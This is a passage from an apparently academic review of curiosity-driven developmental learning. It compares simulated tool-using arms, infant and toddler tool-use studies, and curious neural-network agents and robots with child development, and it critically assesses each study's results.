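A child can learn to copy "eee" without learning to copy "mmm", but it can't pull in a toy with a stick until it can guide its hand to the stick and the stick to the toy. The play-mat robot could bite and bash from the start, so its learning couldn't show much of this dependence between skills. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers in Bordeaux and Rome built simulated learners that had to learn simpler skills before they could use a tool.

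Infants learn to use tools gradually. Guerin, Krüger and Kraft (2013), in *A Survey of the Ontogeny of Tool Use*, reviewed the infant research for robot designers. The Bordeaux researchers take a sequence of three overlapping phases from this survey. Infants first explore the movements of their own bodies, then play with one object at a time, and later explore how objects affect one another.

Zelazo and Kearsley (1980), in *The Emergence of Functional Play in Infants*, measured the later part of this sequence by watching 64 infants play freely for 15 minutes, 16 at each of four ages from 9½ to 15½ months. At 9½ months, 87 per cent of active play was stereotypical: infants mouthed, waved, banged or fingered whatever they held. Relational play, in which infants combine objects, made up 35 per cent at 13½ months. By 15½ months, 52 per cent of play was functional, with infants using toys for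 their proper purposes. The phases overlap, since some infants bang two objects together at 9½ months and older infants still show the earlier kinds of play.

Zelazo and Kearsley suggest that an important cognitive change near the end of the first year may explain the rise of functional play. If the learning progress hypothesis is right, functional play could arise without such a change, because infants should turn to pairs of objects once single objects have become predictable.

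### An arm, two sticks and a ball

In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Tool Use Precursors*, Forestier and Oudeyer (2016) built what they describe as the first model of the curiosity-driven development of tool use. Their simulated arm moves in two dimensions and has three joints and a gripper. The arm is 1 unit long and the ball lies 1.2 units from the arm's base, so the arm can't reach it without a tool. A 0.3-unit stick lies on one side and a 0.6-unit stick on the other. The arm picks up a stick if the gripper closes near its handle, and a magnet at the stick's far end catches the ball if the two come close enough. The learner can then drag the ball into any of ten boxes, five of which only the long stick can reach.

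For each movement, the learner issues a command of 12 numbers and receives 25 numbers describing the result. Nine are for the path and grip of the hand, six for the path of each stick, two for the ball's final position, and two for the boxes. After each movement, the program puts everything back where it was.

One way to learn this task is to treat it as a single mapping from 12 numbers to 25. The other is to divide it into smaller mappings, and Forestier and Oudeyer supplied the division by hand. Their hierarchy has six sensorimotor models:

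| What the model learns to control | What it uses to do so |
|---|---|
| The hand | Arm commands |
| The long stick | The hand |
| The short stick | The hand |
| The ball | The long stick |
| The ball | The short stick |
| The boxes | The ball |

Suppose the program selects the goal of getting the ball into box 7. It looks up the ball position that has come closest to this result before, and then the stick that has brought the ball closest to that position. It retrieves the path the stick took that time, finds a similar path of the hand, and then finds an arm command that produced that hand path. It adds a small random variation to the command and makes the movement. If the program has never moved the ball, it has no useful data to retrieve and the attempt fails, but it still records where the hand went.

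Before each movement, the learner has to choose one of the six models to practise. It then picks a goal for that model at random. In one version it also chooses the model at random. In the curious versions, it chooses according to *interest*, which the program computes from the learner's competence:

C(g) = −‖g − s‖ / d

I(g) = |C(g) − C̄(g)|

Here g is the goal, s is what the learner achieved, and d is the largest possible distance. Using d puts distances for hands, sticks and balls on the same scale. C̄(g) is the learner's average competence at the 20 most similar earlier goals. After each attempt, the program moves the model's overall interest one two-hundredth of the way towards the new value of I(g).

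Because of the absolute value, a model becomes interesting when the learner gets worse at it as well as when it gets better, whereas the vocal learner gave almost no weight to goals at which its competence was falling. The absolute value also counts random fluctuations as progress. If a learner's competence fluctuates around a fixed level, I(g) averages about 0.8 times the standard deviation, because good and bad attempts no longer cancel out. The play-mat program avoided this by averaging errors before subtracting them. The flaw probably matters little here, since nothing in this simulated world moves unless the arm moves it.

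### Sixty runs out of a hundred without curiosity

Forestier and Oudeyer ran each version of the learner 100 times, with 100,000 movements per run. They sorted the movements into three kinds: those where the arm picked up no stick, those where it picked up a stick but missed the ball, and those where it moved the ball with a stick.

They counted a run as similar to infant development if it met three conditions. Stick movements and ball movements both had to rise from zero to more than 10 per cent of the total. After rising, both had to change gradually. Ball movements had to begin rising at least 1,000 movements after stick movements did.

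| Task division | How the learner chooses what to practise | Infant-like runs out of 100 | Median number of abrupt changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random arm commands | 0 | 0 |
| None | Random goals | 0 | 1 |
| Six models | Random model | 60 | 2 |
| Six models | In proportion to interest | 70 | 2 |
| Six models | In proportion to interest, for sticks as well as models | 79 | 1 |
| Six models | Nearly always the most interesting model | 7 | 6 |

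The largest improvement, from 0 to 60, comes from adding the hierarchy, without any curiosity. Without the hierarchy, a random goal requires the hand, both sticks and the ball to do unrelated things at the same time, and most of these combinations are impossible. The learner discovers very little, so the proportions of the three kinds of movement hardly change. With the hierarchy, the learner practises one thing at a time. Even if it chooses what to practise at random, practice with the hand leads it to the sticks, and practice with the sticks leads it to the ball.

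The count was 70 when practice was chosen by interest and 60 when it was chosen at random, but this difference could easily be luck. By an ordinary test of proportions, a gap of ten or more would occur about one time in seven if both versions had the same underlying rate. The gap between 60 and 79 is much harder to attribute to chance. However, the version that reached 79 also differs from the random one in how it chooses between the sticks, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of choosing what to practise by interest.

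Forestier and Oudeyer conclude that the hierarchy is a determining factor and that curiosity reinforces its effect. That seems right for this experiment, although their table doesn't include a learner with curiosity and no hierarchy. They explain that the program can't estimate progress across 25 dimensions at once, so this kind of curiosity needs the hierarchy even to get started, at least in this world.

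The criteria are also easier to meet than they look. The ball can't move unless the arm is holding a stick, so every learner has to pick up a stick before it can move the ball. The criteria mainly test whether there is a delay between the two and whether the changes are smooth. They don't require earlier behaviour to decline. In the curious version that passed 70 times, hand and stick movements did not decline towards the end, whereas infants spend a falling share of their play on mouthing and banging.

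Forestier and Oudeyer's explanation for this is that all six models were still worth practising after 100,000 movements, so a curious learner had no reason to drop any of them. They expect curious and random learners to differ more when some tasks are much quicker to master, because only the curious learner will stop practising those tasks. This is the hypothesis's most distinctive prediction, but their experiment ended too early to test it. They did find that the random learner spent too much time on the hand after learning to use it well enough, and so explored fewer positions of the ball.

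The learner that nearly always practises its most interesting model passed only seven times, although it follows its curiosity more strictly than any of the others. It stays with one model until another becomes more interesting, then switches abruptly, so its progress looks something like Piaget's staircase. The play-mat robot used a similar rule. Whether a curious learner resembles Piaget's staircase or Siegler's overlapping waves depends on how strictly it follows its interest, which the learning progress hypothesis does not specify. Builders who know that infants change gradually can choose a rule that produces gradual change, which makes the learner's resemblance to infants weaker evidence for the hypothesis.

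### How much of the structure must the builders supply?

The hierarchy is a large part of what an infant has to discover. The link from a stick to the ball contains the idea that one object can move another, which infants take months to act on. Forestier and Oudeyer acknowledge that learning the hierarchy is an important problem, but they set it aside.

A companion paper, *Modular Active Curiosity-Driven Discovery of Tool Use* (Forestier and Oudeyer, 2016), removed some of this help. Its learner has 15 separate models, one for the hand and one for each item around it, and each maps arm commands directly to the path of the hand or item. The program doesn't link the items to one another or treat the sticks differently from the rest. One stick has a magnet and the other a patch of hook-and-loop tape, and each can catch one object within range. Most of the other items are useless to the learner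 because four never move, four are out of reach, and a cat and a dog wander at random.

In the run that Forestier and Oudeyer plot, the learner first made progress with its hand. It began to make progress with the magnetic stick after about 10,000 movements, and with the magnetic object after about 20,000. Its interest in the fixed and unreachable objects stayed at zero. A learner can therefore go from hand to stick to object without knowing in advance which things can move which. But it still receives a scene already divided into separate objects. Forestier and Oudeyer also don't report how often random learners followed the same order.

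Forestier and Oudeyer measured how widely each learner explored the possible paths of the two objects it could move. They tried two ways of turning a goal into an arm command. One reuses the closest past example, and the other also interpolates between examples.

| Learner | Median number of different path types, simple recall | Same, with interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| One large model, random goals | 14 | 245 |
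| Fifteen models, chosen at random | 415 | 555 |
| Fifteen models, chosen by progress | 536 | 870 |

With simple recall, dividing the task mattered far more than curiosity. With interpolation, curiosity and dividing the task each added a little over 300 path types, but dividing the task improved accuracy much more. When the researchers used simple recall to test the data that the interpolating learners had collected, the median distance from a target fell from 0.123 to 0.038 with the task divided, and to 0.026 when curiosity was added.

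This last gain disappeared when the researchers made the sticks wobble at random in the gripper. The interpolating learners then missed by 0.216 with random choice and 0.215 with curious choice. The learners that relied on recall throughout did slightly worse with curiosity, missing by 0.285 instead of 0.248. Infants' grip is unsteady, so a benefit that depends on a perfectly rigid grip may not carry over to them.

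### Toddlers who keep reaching with their hands

Children who have discovered that a tool works don't always go on using it. Zhe Chen and Robert Siegler tested this in 2000 with children aged about 1½ and 2½. Each child saw a toy out of reach and six tools, only one of which could retrieve it. According to Macmillan's *Toddlers' problem solving*, the child had to consider both the length of the shaft and the angle of the head. Each child faced three such problems, with tools of different shapes and appearance.

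In the control condition, the mother asked the child to get the toy. In the hint condition, the experimenter also suggested the right tool, and in the modelling condition the experimenter showed the child how to use it. Children leaned forward and reached with a hand, tried a tool, asked their mothers for help, or walked round the table to look at the toy from another side. About three-quarters of the children used at least three strategies.

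*Overlapping Waves in Tool Use Development* (Forestier and Oudeyer, 2016) reports the following results. The last column shows how often a child did something other than use a tool after first using one.

| Condition | Age | Children who got the toy with a tool by the end | Other behaviour after first using a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1½ years | Under 10% | 84% of trials |
| Control | 2½ years | Under 20% | 48% of trials |
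| Hint or modelling | 1½ years | A large proportion | About 20% of trials |
| Hint or modelling | 2½ years | Most | 4% of trials |

Chen and Siegler saw a clear pattern of overlapping waves, because tool use gradually rose and reaching gradually fell after a hint or demonstration. Forestier and Oudeyer object that these trends were averages across children. The average would change smoothly even if every child switched abruptly and permanently from reaching to using a tool, each on a different trial. The last column shows that children who had received help mostly stuck with tools, and that only the control children kept mixing their strategies.

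But the control children don't show a complete wave pattern either. Their average use of tools stayed about the same throughout, so they had several strategies at once without shifting from one to another. The children who had help did shift, but their strategies overlapped little. Forestier and Oudeyer suggest that the control children may not have had enough time to discover what the tool could do.

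There is also some doubt about what the children were trying to do. Researchers usually assume that a child in this situation wants the toy. Forestier and Oudeyer propose that a child might also want to find out which method gets it, which would be a reason to try methods that usually fail.

To compare these motives, they simulated the months of play at home and the visit to the laboratory. The simulated arm could pick up a toy directly or use a stick to reach it. At home, each learner made between 1,000 and 10,000 movements, and the program placed the toy within reach every 20 movements. Now and then a learner knocked the toy out of reach and found that the stick could bring it back. In the laboratory, each learner faced three problems in which only the stick could reach the toy, with 200 attempts at each. To represent the mother's request, they no longer let the learner choose to practise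 with its hand or the stick for their own sake.

Forestier and Oudeyer gave the learners four rules for choosing between hand and stick. Two rules used competence, meaning how well each method should work given the toy's position. The other two used progress. For a toy position the learner had already tried, the program scored each attempt by how far the hand or stick stayed from the toy and how far the toy ended from the target. Progress was the difference between the average score in the first half of the attempts and the average in the second half. If reaching by hand scored 0.6 every time, its progress was zero, while a stick whose average score went from 0.8 to 0.4 had a progress of 0.4.

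For each measure, one rule nearly always chose the method with the higher value, and the other chose each method in proportion to its value. Siegler's models of how children choose between addition methods use the proportional rule, based on success.

All four types of learner improved with experience and from one problem to the next. Among learners that chose methods in proportion to progress, the share that solved the first problem rose from 25 per cent after 1,000 movements at home to 50 per cent after 10,000. Among those that chose in proportion to competence, 21 per cent solved the first problem after 1,000 movements at home, 27 per cent the second and 33 per cent the third. Learners that nearly always chose the most competent method did worst, by 5 to 20 percentage points. Choosing in proportion to progress worked slightly better than choosing in proportion to competence.

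Forestier and Oudeyer call these rates compatible with the toddlers' results. The direction is the same, but the numbers are not very close. Even among the older control children, fewer than 20 per cent succeeded, and no toddler made 200 attempts at one problem.

Only the two proportional rules produced overlapping strategies, whether they followed competence or progress. This result almost follows from the rules. A learner that takes the better method at least 95 per cent of the time can't make much use of the other, while one that chooses each method in proportion to its value will use both as long as each has some value. The overlap in toddlers is therefore some evidence of how they choose, but it can't show that curiosity drives the choice. Forestier and Oudeyer claim only that progress is a possible alternative to the measure in Siegler's models.

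As with babbled syllables, the two measures should lead to different choices once a method works well, because only a child who chooses by progress should then lose interest in it. The 2½-year-olds who had help returned to other strategies in only 4 per cent of trials, so they seem more likely to have been choosing by how much they wanted the toy. Forestier and Oudeyer attribute this to the experimenter, whose hint or demonstration drew attention to the tool. Three problems may also have been too few for the tool to become boring. Forestier and Oudeyer suggest that children may switch between the two motives, depending on how much they want the toy and what adults encourage them to do.

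### Asking for the toy instead

Some of Chen and Siegler's toddlers asked their mothers for the toy. *A Unified Model of Speech and Tool Use Early Development* (Forestier and Oudeyer, 2017) combines a simulated arm with the vocal tract simulator from the earlier speech experiments, so the learner can also ask for a toy. The learner has three toys, one stick and a caregiver. Toys can appear beyond the reach of both the hand and the stick.

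The caregiver knows six words, each made of three vowels, such as "uye". Three are the toys' names, and the other three mean nothing to the learner. When the learner touches a toy with its hand, the caregiver says the toy's name. When an arm movement touches nothing, the caregiver says one of the meaningless words, as if talking to another adult. If the learner says something close enough to a toy's name, the caregiver moves that toy within reach.

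The learner has ten sensorimotor models. Three are for moving the toys with the arm, three are for moving them with the voice, and the others are for controlling the hand, the stick, the learner's own sounds, and the sounds the caregiver makes when the learner touches a toy. At each step, the learner picks a model and a goal for it at random. When it practises its own sounds, it tries to copy the caregiver half the time. The learner doesn't measure its progress, so the experiment tests goal babbling and the division into models without curiosity-driven choice.

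Forestier and Oudeyer ran 500 learners for 80,000 steps each, then tested how each tried to retrieve toys at different distances. When a toy was close enough for the hand, stick or voice to work, learners used the hand in about 65 per cent of trials and the stick and voice in 15 to 20 per cent each. At the far edge, where only the voice could work, they used the voice in 49 per cent of trials, the hand in 38 per cent and the stick in 13 per cent.

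These learners therefore kept using several strategies, including useless ones, even though they tried to choose the best one every time. They still reached for distant toys because reaching had worked for toys that were only slightly closer. Poor generalisation can look like exploring alternatives. Toddlers who lean towards a toy they can't reach may be making the same mistake, without being curious about whether leaning works. The percentages pool all 500 learners, though, so they don't show how much any single learner mixed its strategies.

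The learners became better at saying the names of toys than the meaningless words, probably because they practised the names more. The median error was 0.23 for names and 0.30 for the other words, and the caregiver recognised anything below 0.4. The learner spent about a tenth of the 80,000 steps on each of the three models for moving a toy with the voice, and once it had found a toy's name, it often reused the name when trying to get that toy. It practised the meaningless words only when it explored sounds or copied the caregiver.

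Forestier and Oudeyer predict that infants will learn to say an object's name accurately sooner if they play with the object and a caregiver responds. They cite evidence that infants are early to learn the names of objects they often see at 8½ to 10½ months. They acknowledge another explanation, that seeing an object often makes it easier to work out which word refers to it. An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing caregivers who hand over the named toy with caregivers who only say its name.

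They also point out that none of their learners plan. A learner that picks up a stick and pulls in a toy makes one continuous movement, which it found by varying earlier movements. An infant who does the same thing may therefore not have worked out the steps in advance.

### Why rake use seems to appear suddenly

Infants begin to use one object on another at around eight months, but they can't use a rake to fetch a separate toy until about 18 months. The usual explanation for this delay is still planning. In *The emergence of use of a rake-like tool*, Fagard, Rat-Fischer and O'Regan (2014) followed five infants to see how the skill develops. They seated each infant at a table with an attractive toy just out of reach and a plain white cardboard rake within reach. Sometimes the toy lay inside the head of the rake, so that pulling the rake brought the toy along, and sometimes there was a gap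 between them.

At 12 months, infants sometimes got the toy when it lay against the rake, but they may have succeeded without understanding why. When there was a gap between the toy and the rake, their attention shifted between the two over the following months. Sometimes they touched the toy with the rake without trying to bring it closer. Then they began, fairly suddenly, to rake it in. One infant succeeded at 16 months, three at 18 and the last at 20. No single kind of behaviour consistently increased before success. Fagard and colleagues think that several abilities probably combined at that point.

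*Intrinsic Motivations and Planning to Explain Tool-Use Development* (Seepanomwan, Caligiore and colleagues, 2020) tested two explanations for this pattern. Under the planning hypothesis, younger infants already have the necessary movements but can't think far enough ahead to combine them. Under the motivation hypothesis, infants can plan, but they become interested enough in playing with pairs of objects to learn the necessary movements at home only when they are older.

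The robot is a simulated iCub, a humanoid designed for research on cognitive development, with a rake fixed to its hand. During play at home, it moves its arm at random while a camera takes pictures before and after each movement. If the robot detects that the toy has moved, it practises until it can produce that effect reliably. There are five such effects: pushing the toy in each of four directions and hitting it from above. The robot also learns to pull in the rake alone and to pull in a toy that is already behind the rake's head. Through this practice, it learns which actions work in which situations and what the scene will look like afterwards.

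In the laboratory, when the toy lies far from the rake, the robot must first get the head of the rake behind the toy and then pull. It plans by simulating sequences of up to five actions and strengthening those that end with the toy nearby.

To represent ages 14 to 24 months under the planning hypothesis, Seepanomwan and colleagues gave the robot all seven actions and raised the number of imagined sequences from 0 to 50. Under the motivation hypothesis, they always allowed 50 sequences but raised the number of effects interesting enough for the robot to learn an action for them, so its actions increased from three to seven. They ran ten simulated infants under each hypothesis.

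| | Planning hypothesis | Motivation hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| What increases with age | Number of imagined sequences | Number of actions learned in play |
| Correlation with infants' average success when the toy was far from the rake | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Success of each simulated infant | Rises gradually | Jumps suddenly, at different ages |

Both versions matched the average success of the 60 infants in an earlier experiment about equally well. In one simulated infant under the planning hypothesis, the probability of starting with the right action rose from 0.19 to 0.98 over the simulated months. Under the motivation hypothesis, an infant failed completely until it learned an action that could hook the toy, and then soon succeeded. This jump was closer to how the five real infants behaved, and it remained when the robot combined its actions by trial and error instead of planning.

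The case for motivation is weaker than this suggests, mainly because the researchers decided how the robot should change with age. They increased its planning ability in small steps, so success rose gradually, and they added actions one at a time, so the robot succeeded once it had the crucial action. But planning could also develop in a jump. A robot that could imagine only one action ahead would always fail at a task that needs two, and might succeed as soon as it could imagine the second. Seepanomwan and colleagues did not test this version. They also acknowledge that a model with so many mechanisms and parameters can fit different data.

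The robot practises an effect because it has detected a new kind of change. Learning progress doesn't motivate it either, because it never compares how fast it is improving at different activities. The researchers suggest that infants' interests might widen through maturation or because infants find more effects to explore. If maturation is the reason, the explanation includes the kind of timetable that the learning progress hypothesis was meant to make unnecessary.

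The two hypotheses also leave out a simpler failure, in which a child knows what to do but can't do it accurately. In *A Task and Motion Approach to the Development of Planning*, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020) divide a plan into an outline of the steps and the detailed movements that carry them out, and argue that the interaction between the two can account for patterns of success and failure in children's tool use. For example, at 18 months one of the simulated infants used an action that should have hooked the toy and then pulled, but the movement it had learned missed the toy.

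Success with the rake may not have come as suddenly as it seemed. Fagard and colleagues saw the infants about once a month, and the average ages at the fourth and fifth sessions were nearly two months apart. Adolph and colleagues used daily records to show that gaps this long can make a skill that comes and goes seem to appear suddenly. When infants failed, an adult also showed them how to use the rake, up to three times in a session. Their later success may be due as much to these demonstrations as to play at home, especially since they began to benefit from the demonstrations at about the same age as they began to succeed.

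Seepanomwan and colleagues propose testing the motivation hypothesis on real infants by giving one group toys that they can use as tools on other toys, giving another group toys that they can't use this way, and then comparing how well both groups use a new tool. A difference would show that playing with one toy as a tool on another helps. It would not explain why infants choose such play at home, where they can also keep banging a single toy on the floor.

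## Neural-network agents that play with objects and follow instructions

The learners described so far started with a world divided into objects. The play-mat robot had a sensor that detected tagged objects, and Forestier and Oudeyer's tool users had a separate model for each stick or toy. A neural network can instead learn from camera images, without anyone telling it what counts as an object. Several groups have built such curious agents since 2018, which makes it possible to check whether ordered stages still appear when the builders supply less of the structure.

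### Seeking out bad predictions

In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) put a simulated agent in a 10-by-10-metre room with one or two simple solid shapes. The agent is a sphere with a camera. It can turn, move forwards or backwards, and push or twist any object that is in view and within two metres.

Two networks learn at the same time. The *world model* is trained to infer an action from the images before and after it. The *self-model* estimates how large the world model's errors will be over the next few steps if the agent takes a given action. At each step the agent samples 1,000 possible actions and favours those with the largest expected error.

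This makes the agent an error seeker, like the learner in the earlier four-activity example that ended up practising only noise. Nothing in this room moves at random, so the agent is fairly safe from that problem, but some actions are still impossible to work out from the images. If the agent presses an object into the floor, the object stays still whatever the force, so the agent can't tell how hard it pressed.

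| Stage | What the agent mostly does | World model's error |
|---|---|---|
| First | Moves itself about | Falls |
| Second | Stays close to one object and acts on it | Rises |
| Third, with two objects in the room | Gathers both objects and acts on them together | Rises further |

Haber and colleagues describe an agent that learns how its own movements work, gets "bored", and moves on to objects. They compared it with four other agents and recorded how often each had an object within reach and in view.

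| Agent | Share of frames with an object in play |
|---|---|
| Full curious agent | 61.1% |
| Curious, but with the world model's image-processing layers frozen at random settings | 47.9% |
| Curious, but predicting a compressed version of the next image | 12.8% |
| Random actions, with the same layers frozen | 0.5% |
| Random actions, with nothing frozen | 0.4% |

The random agent with nothing frozen learned to predict its own movements as well as the full curious agent did, but both random agents almost never encountered an object. The infant-like order disappeared in this room when agents acted at random, whereas most of it remained in the tool-use experiments when learners chose at random. This experiment is therefore better evidence that curiosity can produce a sequence of behaviour.

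The boredom explanation is less certain. A companion paper, *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018), points out that the agent must first learn which actions lead to large errors. Until then it behaves much like the random agent, and in a large room with few objects, a random agent mostly moves around. The first stage therefore may not reflect any interest in movement.

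The curious agent with frozen image processing also casts doubt on the idea that mastering movement comes first. It correctly identified its own forward and backward movements only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the full agent, yet it had an object in play in almost half of all frames.

Haber and colleagues also gave the agent some help in finding objects interesting. In the one-object experiment, the self-model only had to predict whether the error would exceed a threshold, which they set above almost all the errors from self-motion and below almost all those from playing with an object. The third stage appeared when they set the self-model to predict 40 steps ahead, but not 5 or 20.

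When Haber and colleagues halved the room's length and width and the agent's speed, the same milestones appeared about four times as fast. The smaller room has a quarter of the floor area, so the timing may depend largely on how often the agent comes across an object. The researchers call the stages robust, but they don't count how many independent runs followed the whole sequence.

The agent's move from one object to two resembles the growth of relational play that Zelazo and Kearsley saw around the end of the first year. The earlier part of its sequence fits less well, because infants handle objects before they can cross a room. Haber and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored infants' limited mobility and motor control, and present the agent as a proof of principle.

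### Partners that move and respond

*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) replaced error seeking with learning progress. The agent stands in the middle of a room and can only turn to look around. Spheres in each quarter of the room stay still, move back and forth, move at random, or behave like living things. For example, one sphere may chase another, or hide when the agent looks at it. The agent can watch only one of these behaviours at a time.

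To measure progress, the program keeps two copies of the world model. One is up to date, and the other follows slowly behind it:

θ_old ← γ·θ_old + (1 − γ)·θ_new

θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the network, and γ is 0.9995, so the old copy lags by about 2,000 updates on average. The agent's reward is the old copy's error minus the new copy's error on the same events, so turning from a difficult scene to an easy one doesn't count as progress. *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, the play-mat algorithm, had to divide experience into regions to avoid that mistake, but this method doesn't need to.

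The agent still had other help. Kim and colleagues supplied the positions of the spheres in view, so the network didn't have to find them in an image. They also specified which spheres influenced one another, after a network without this information had learned poorly.

The agent turned to the lifelike spheres early on and lost interest once it could predict them, as the learning progress hypothesis predicts. In a harder version of the room, three of the four quarters contained random motion. Kim and colleagues tested each kind of agent with eight different lifelike behaviours in the remaining quarter. The error seeker fixated on the random motion in all eight cases, a novelty seeker in four, and the progress seeker in none. But their plots compare attention to the lifelike spheres with average attention to all the others, so they can't show whether the agent also worked through the simpler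 spheres in order.

In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023) gave the agent two arms and a caregiver who plays games. The agent starts a game by pointing an arm at something for five time steps. If it points at the caregiver, they play hide and seek. If it points at the pink ball, the caregiver rolls it to the agent, and if it points at the green ball, the caregiver throws it around the room. The agent's only reward comes from its own curiosity. The researchers tested five kinds of curiosity and a random agent, with three runs of each.

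| What the agent seeks | Episodes in which it started a game |
|---|---|
| Novelty | 91% |
| Outcomes on which ten predictors disagree | 87% |
| Large errors | 73% |
| Progress since a recent version of its model | 42% |
| Nothing (random actions) | 39% |
| Progress since a slowly updated version, as in Kim's study | 14% |

This result fits poorly with the learning progress hypothesis. On the play mat, seeking progress led the robot to the adult, but here the agent using the measure that had worked best for watching spheres started fewer games than chance. It may have found enough progress in simpler activities, but Doyle and colleagues did not test that explanation. The error seeker started many games, but in the rolling game it spent most of its time knocking the ball back and forth between its arms, because it never learned to predict the result.

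Each kind of curiosity also produced its own pattern of games over time, consistent across the three runs. The agent that sought novelty divided its time among the games in fairly stable proportions, whereas the agent that sought disagreement kept shifting between them. The body, the room and the caregiver were the same, so changing the motivation alone can change an agent's trajectory. Doyle and colleagues leave for future work the question of which trajectory, if any, resembles an infant's.

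In a second experiment, the researchers varied how often the caregiver was willing to respond. Agents whose caregiver responded in 5 per cent of episodes or fewer concentrated on their own bodies. When the caregiver responded in at least 95 per cent of episodes, the balls and the caregiver became harder to predict, and the agents' own bodies became easier to predict. A shift from exploring the body to exploring the world could therefore depend on other people as well as on curiosity.

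### A robot that obeys commands

Curiosity can change the speed of learning without changing its order, as in the earlier example with four activities. It would change the order if, for example, a curious learner mastered one action after 20,000 rounds of practice and another after 40,000, while a learner without curiosity needed 60,000 rounds for the first and 50,000 for the second. Researchers can detect such a swap only if they compare the two kinds of learner on each action separately.

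*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), cited earlier for its ten robots, comes close to such a comparison. Tinker, Doya and Tani simulated a robot like a small truck crane, with two wheels and a two-jointed arm. It has a camera that produces 16-by-16-pixel images, 16 touch sensors, and a sense of its arm's position.

In each episode the robot receives a command such as "push left red pillar". Six verbs, six colours and five objects give 180 possible commands. The researchers trained the robots on only 60 of them and used the other 120 to test whether the robots could combine familiar words in new ways. An episode ends after 30 steps, or sooner if the robot carries out the command. If the robot does something that matches a command, even one it was not given, a second voice names what it has done.

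The robot's curiosity differs from both error seeking and learning progress. For each sense, a network maintains an estimate of the hidden state of the world, in the form of a bell-shaped probability distribution. Let p be the estimate before an observation and q the estimate after it. The reward for curiosity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

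curiosity = D_KL(q ‖ p)

If the two distributions have the same standard deviation, the divergence is half the square of the distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. An observation that leaves the estimate unchanged gives a reward of 0, one that moves it by one standard deviation gives 0.5, and one that moves it by two gives 2. The robot seeks observations that change its estimate, whereas an agent that seeks learning progress looks for activities in which its errors have been falling. As the network learns, it reduces the same divergence, so familiar events gradually become less rewarding.

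Tinker and colleagues compared robots with three levels of curiosity. Some had none, some were curious about vision, touch and arm position, and some were also curious about the voice that named their actions. All received one reward for carrying out the command and another for varying their movements, so even the robots without curiosity learned from rewards rather than choosing actions at random.

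At each level of curiosity, ten robots that differed only in their random numbers trained for 60,000 epochs of one play episode each. Robots with more curiosity performed better on the untrained commands. The researchers then trained the robots without curiosity for twice as long.

| Curiosity | Epochs | Success on untrained commands |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 60,000 | 85.1% |
| None | 60,000 | 41% |
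| None | 120,000 | 80.8% |

Curiosity roughly halved the training the robots needed, but Tinker and colleagues conclude that it isn't strictly necessary for this kind of generalisation. The predictive network may matter more. A conventional learner without this network had almost no success when trained on all six verbs, though it reached about 59 per cent success on untrained commands when trained on only three of the six.

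The researchers had expected the robots to master simple actions before complex ones, but the results only partly supported this. The fully curious robots learned to push an object left or right more slowly than they learned the other actions. They showed no clear difference in how quickly they learned to watch an object, be near it, touch its top and push it forward.

Difficulty, rather than curiosity, could plausibly explain why the robots learn the sideways pushes late. To push an object forward, the robot can drive into it and needs to move it only 0.1 metres. To push it left or right, the robot must move it 0.2 metres while its wheels turn slowly, so it has to use its arm. This should be harder for any learner. Tinker and colleagues show that curiosity changed the speed of learning, but they do not test whether the robots without curiosity mastered the actions in a different order.

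The design also makes a change in order less likely. On the play mat, the robot could spend hours biting things and leave bashing until later. Here, a tutor sets the command for every episode, so the robot can't put off difficult commands until it is ready for them. It can follow its own interests only within each episode's 30 steps.

### Five parallels with children

Tinker and colleagues draw five parallels with child development, including the slow start on sideways pushing and the faster learning of curious robots. They suggest that intrinsic motivation may similarly help infants learn a lot from little experience.

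They also compare the robots with children who generalise from only a few examples of language. When they reduced the vocabulary to 48 possible commands and again trained the robots on a third of them, success on untrained commands fell from 85.1 to 29 per cent. The researchers conclude that a larger set of combinations makes generalisation easier. However, although the share of commands used in training was the same, the robots with more words also had more examples of each word in different combinations. Each verb appeared in about ten training commands with the full vocabulary and about four with the smallest.

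The robots' learning also parallels the psychologist Michael Tomasello's proposal that children first learn each verb in its own narrow context, as a "verb island", and only later use verbs freely in new combinations. The robots succeeded at trained commands well before untrained ones, but almost any learner would, having practised only the trained ones. The robots' internal representations are more informative. Halfway through training, the verbs formed somewhat different patterns depending on the colour in the command. By the end, they formed the same pattern for every colour, which suggests that the network had learned to represent verbs and colours separately.

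The last parallel is with children who say "went", switch to "goed" as they learn the general rule, and later return to "went". To imitate such exceptions, Tinker and colleagues swapped the meanings of two commands. The robot had to go near the green pole when the tutor said "watch magenta pillar", and watch the magenta pillar when the tutor said "be near green pole".

Nine of the ten robots improved on these commands, got worse, and then improved again. Without the swap, success on the same commands rose steadily in all ten robots. In one robot that the researchers examined closely, the network grouped "watch magenta pillar" with the other "watch" commands midway through training, and with the "be near" commands by the end. The robots' final success rates on the exceptions ranged from 5 to 90 per cent.

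This U-shaped curve is the closest match to a specific pattern in children, but it probably doesn't depend on curiosity. The researchers cite David Rumelhart and James McClelland's 1986 neural network for English past tenses, which produced a similar curve even though it did not choose its own examples. An order can therefore come from how a network generalises, with or without curiosity.

Tinker and colleagues say the resemblance to infants is limited. Infants have months of sensory and social experience before they understand much language, and they produce single words before combining them. The robots hear complete three-part commands from the first episode.

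### When the motivation changes

In all these agents, the form of curiosity stays the same throughout training. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* explores the alternative, in which the motivation itself changes. Its author, Alan Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, trained agents on two grid-world tasks, in which they had to find a key, unlock a door, and reach a target or pick up a ball. Besides the reward for finishing, they received three smaller ones:

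- *agency*, for any action that changes the agent's position, direction or what it is carrying;
- *novelty*, equal to 1/√N on the Nth visit to a state, so it falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth;
- *reactivity*, which increases as the agent gets closer to the goal.

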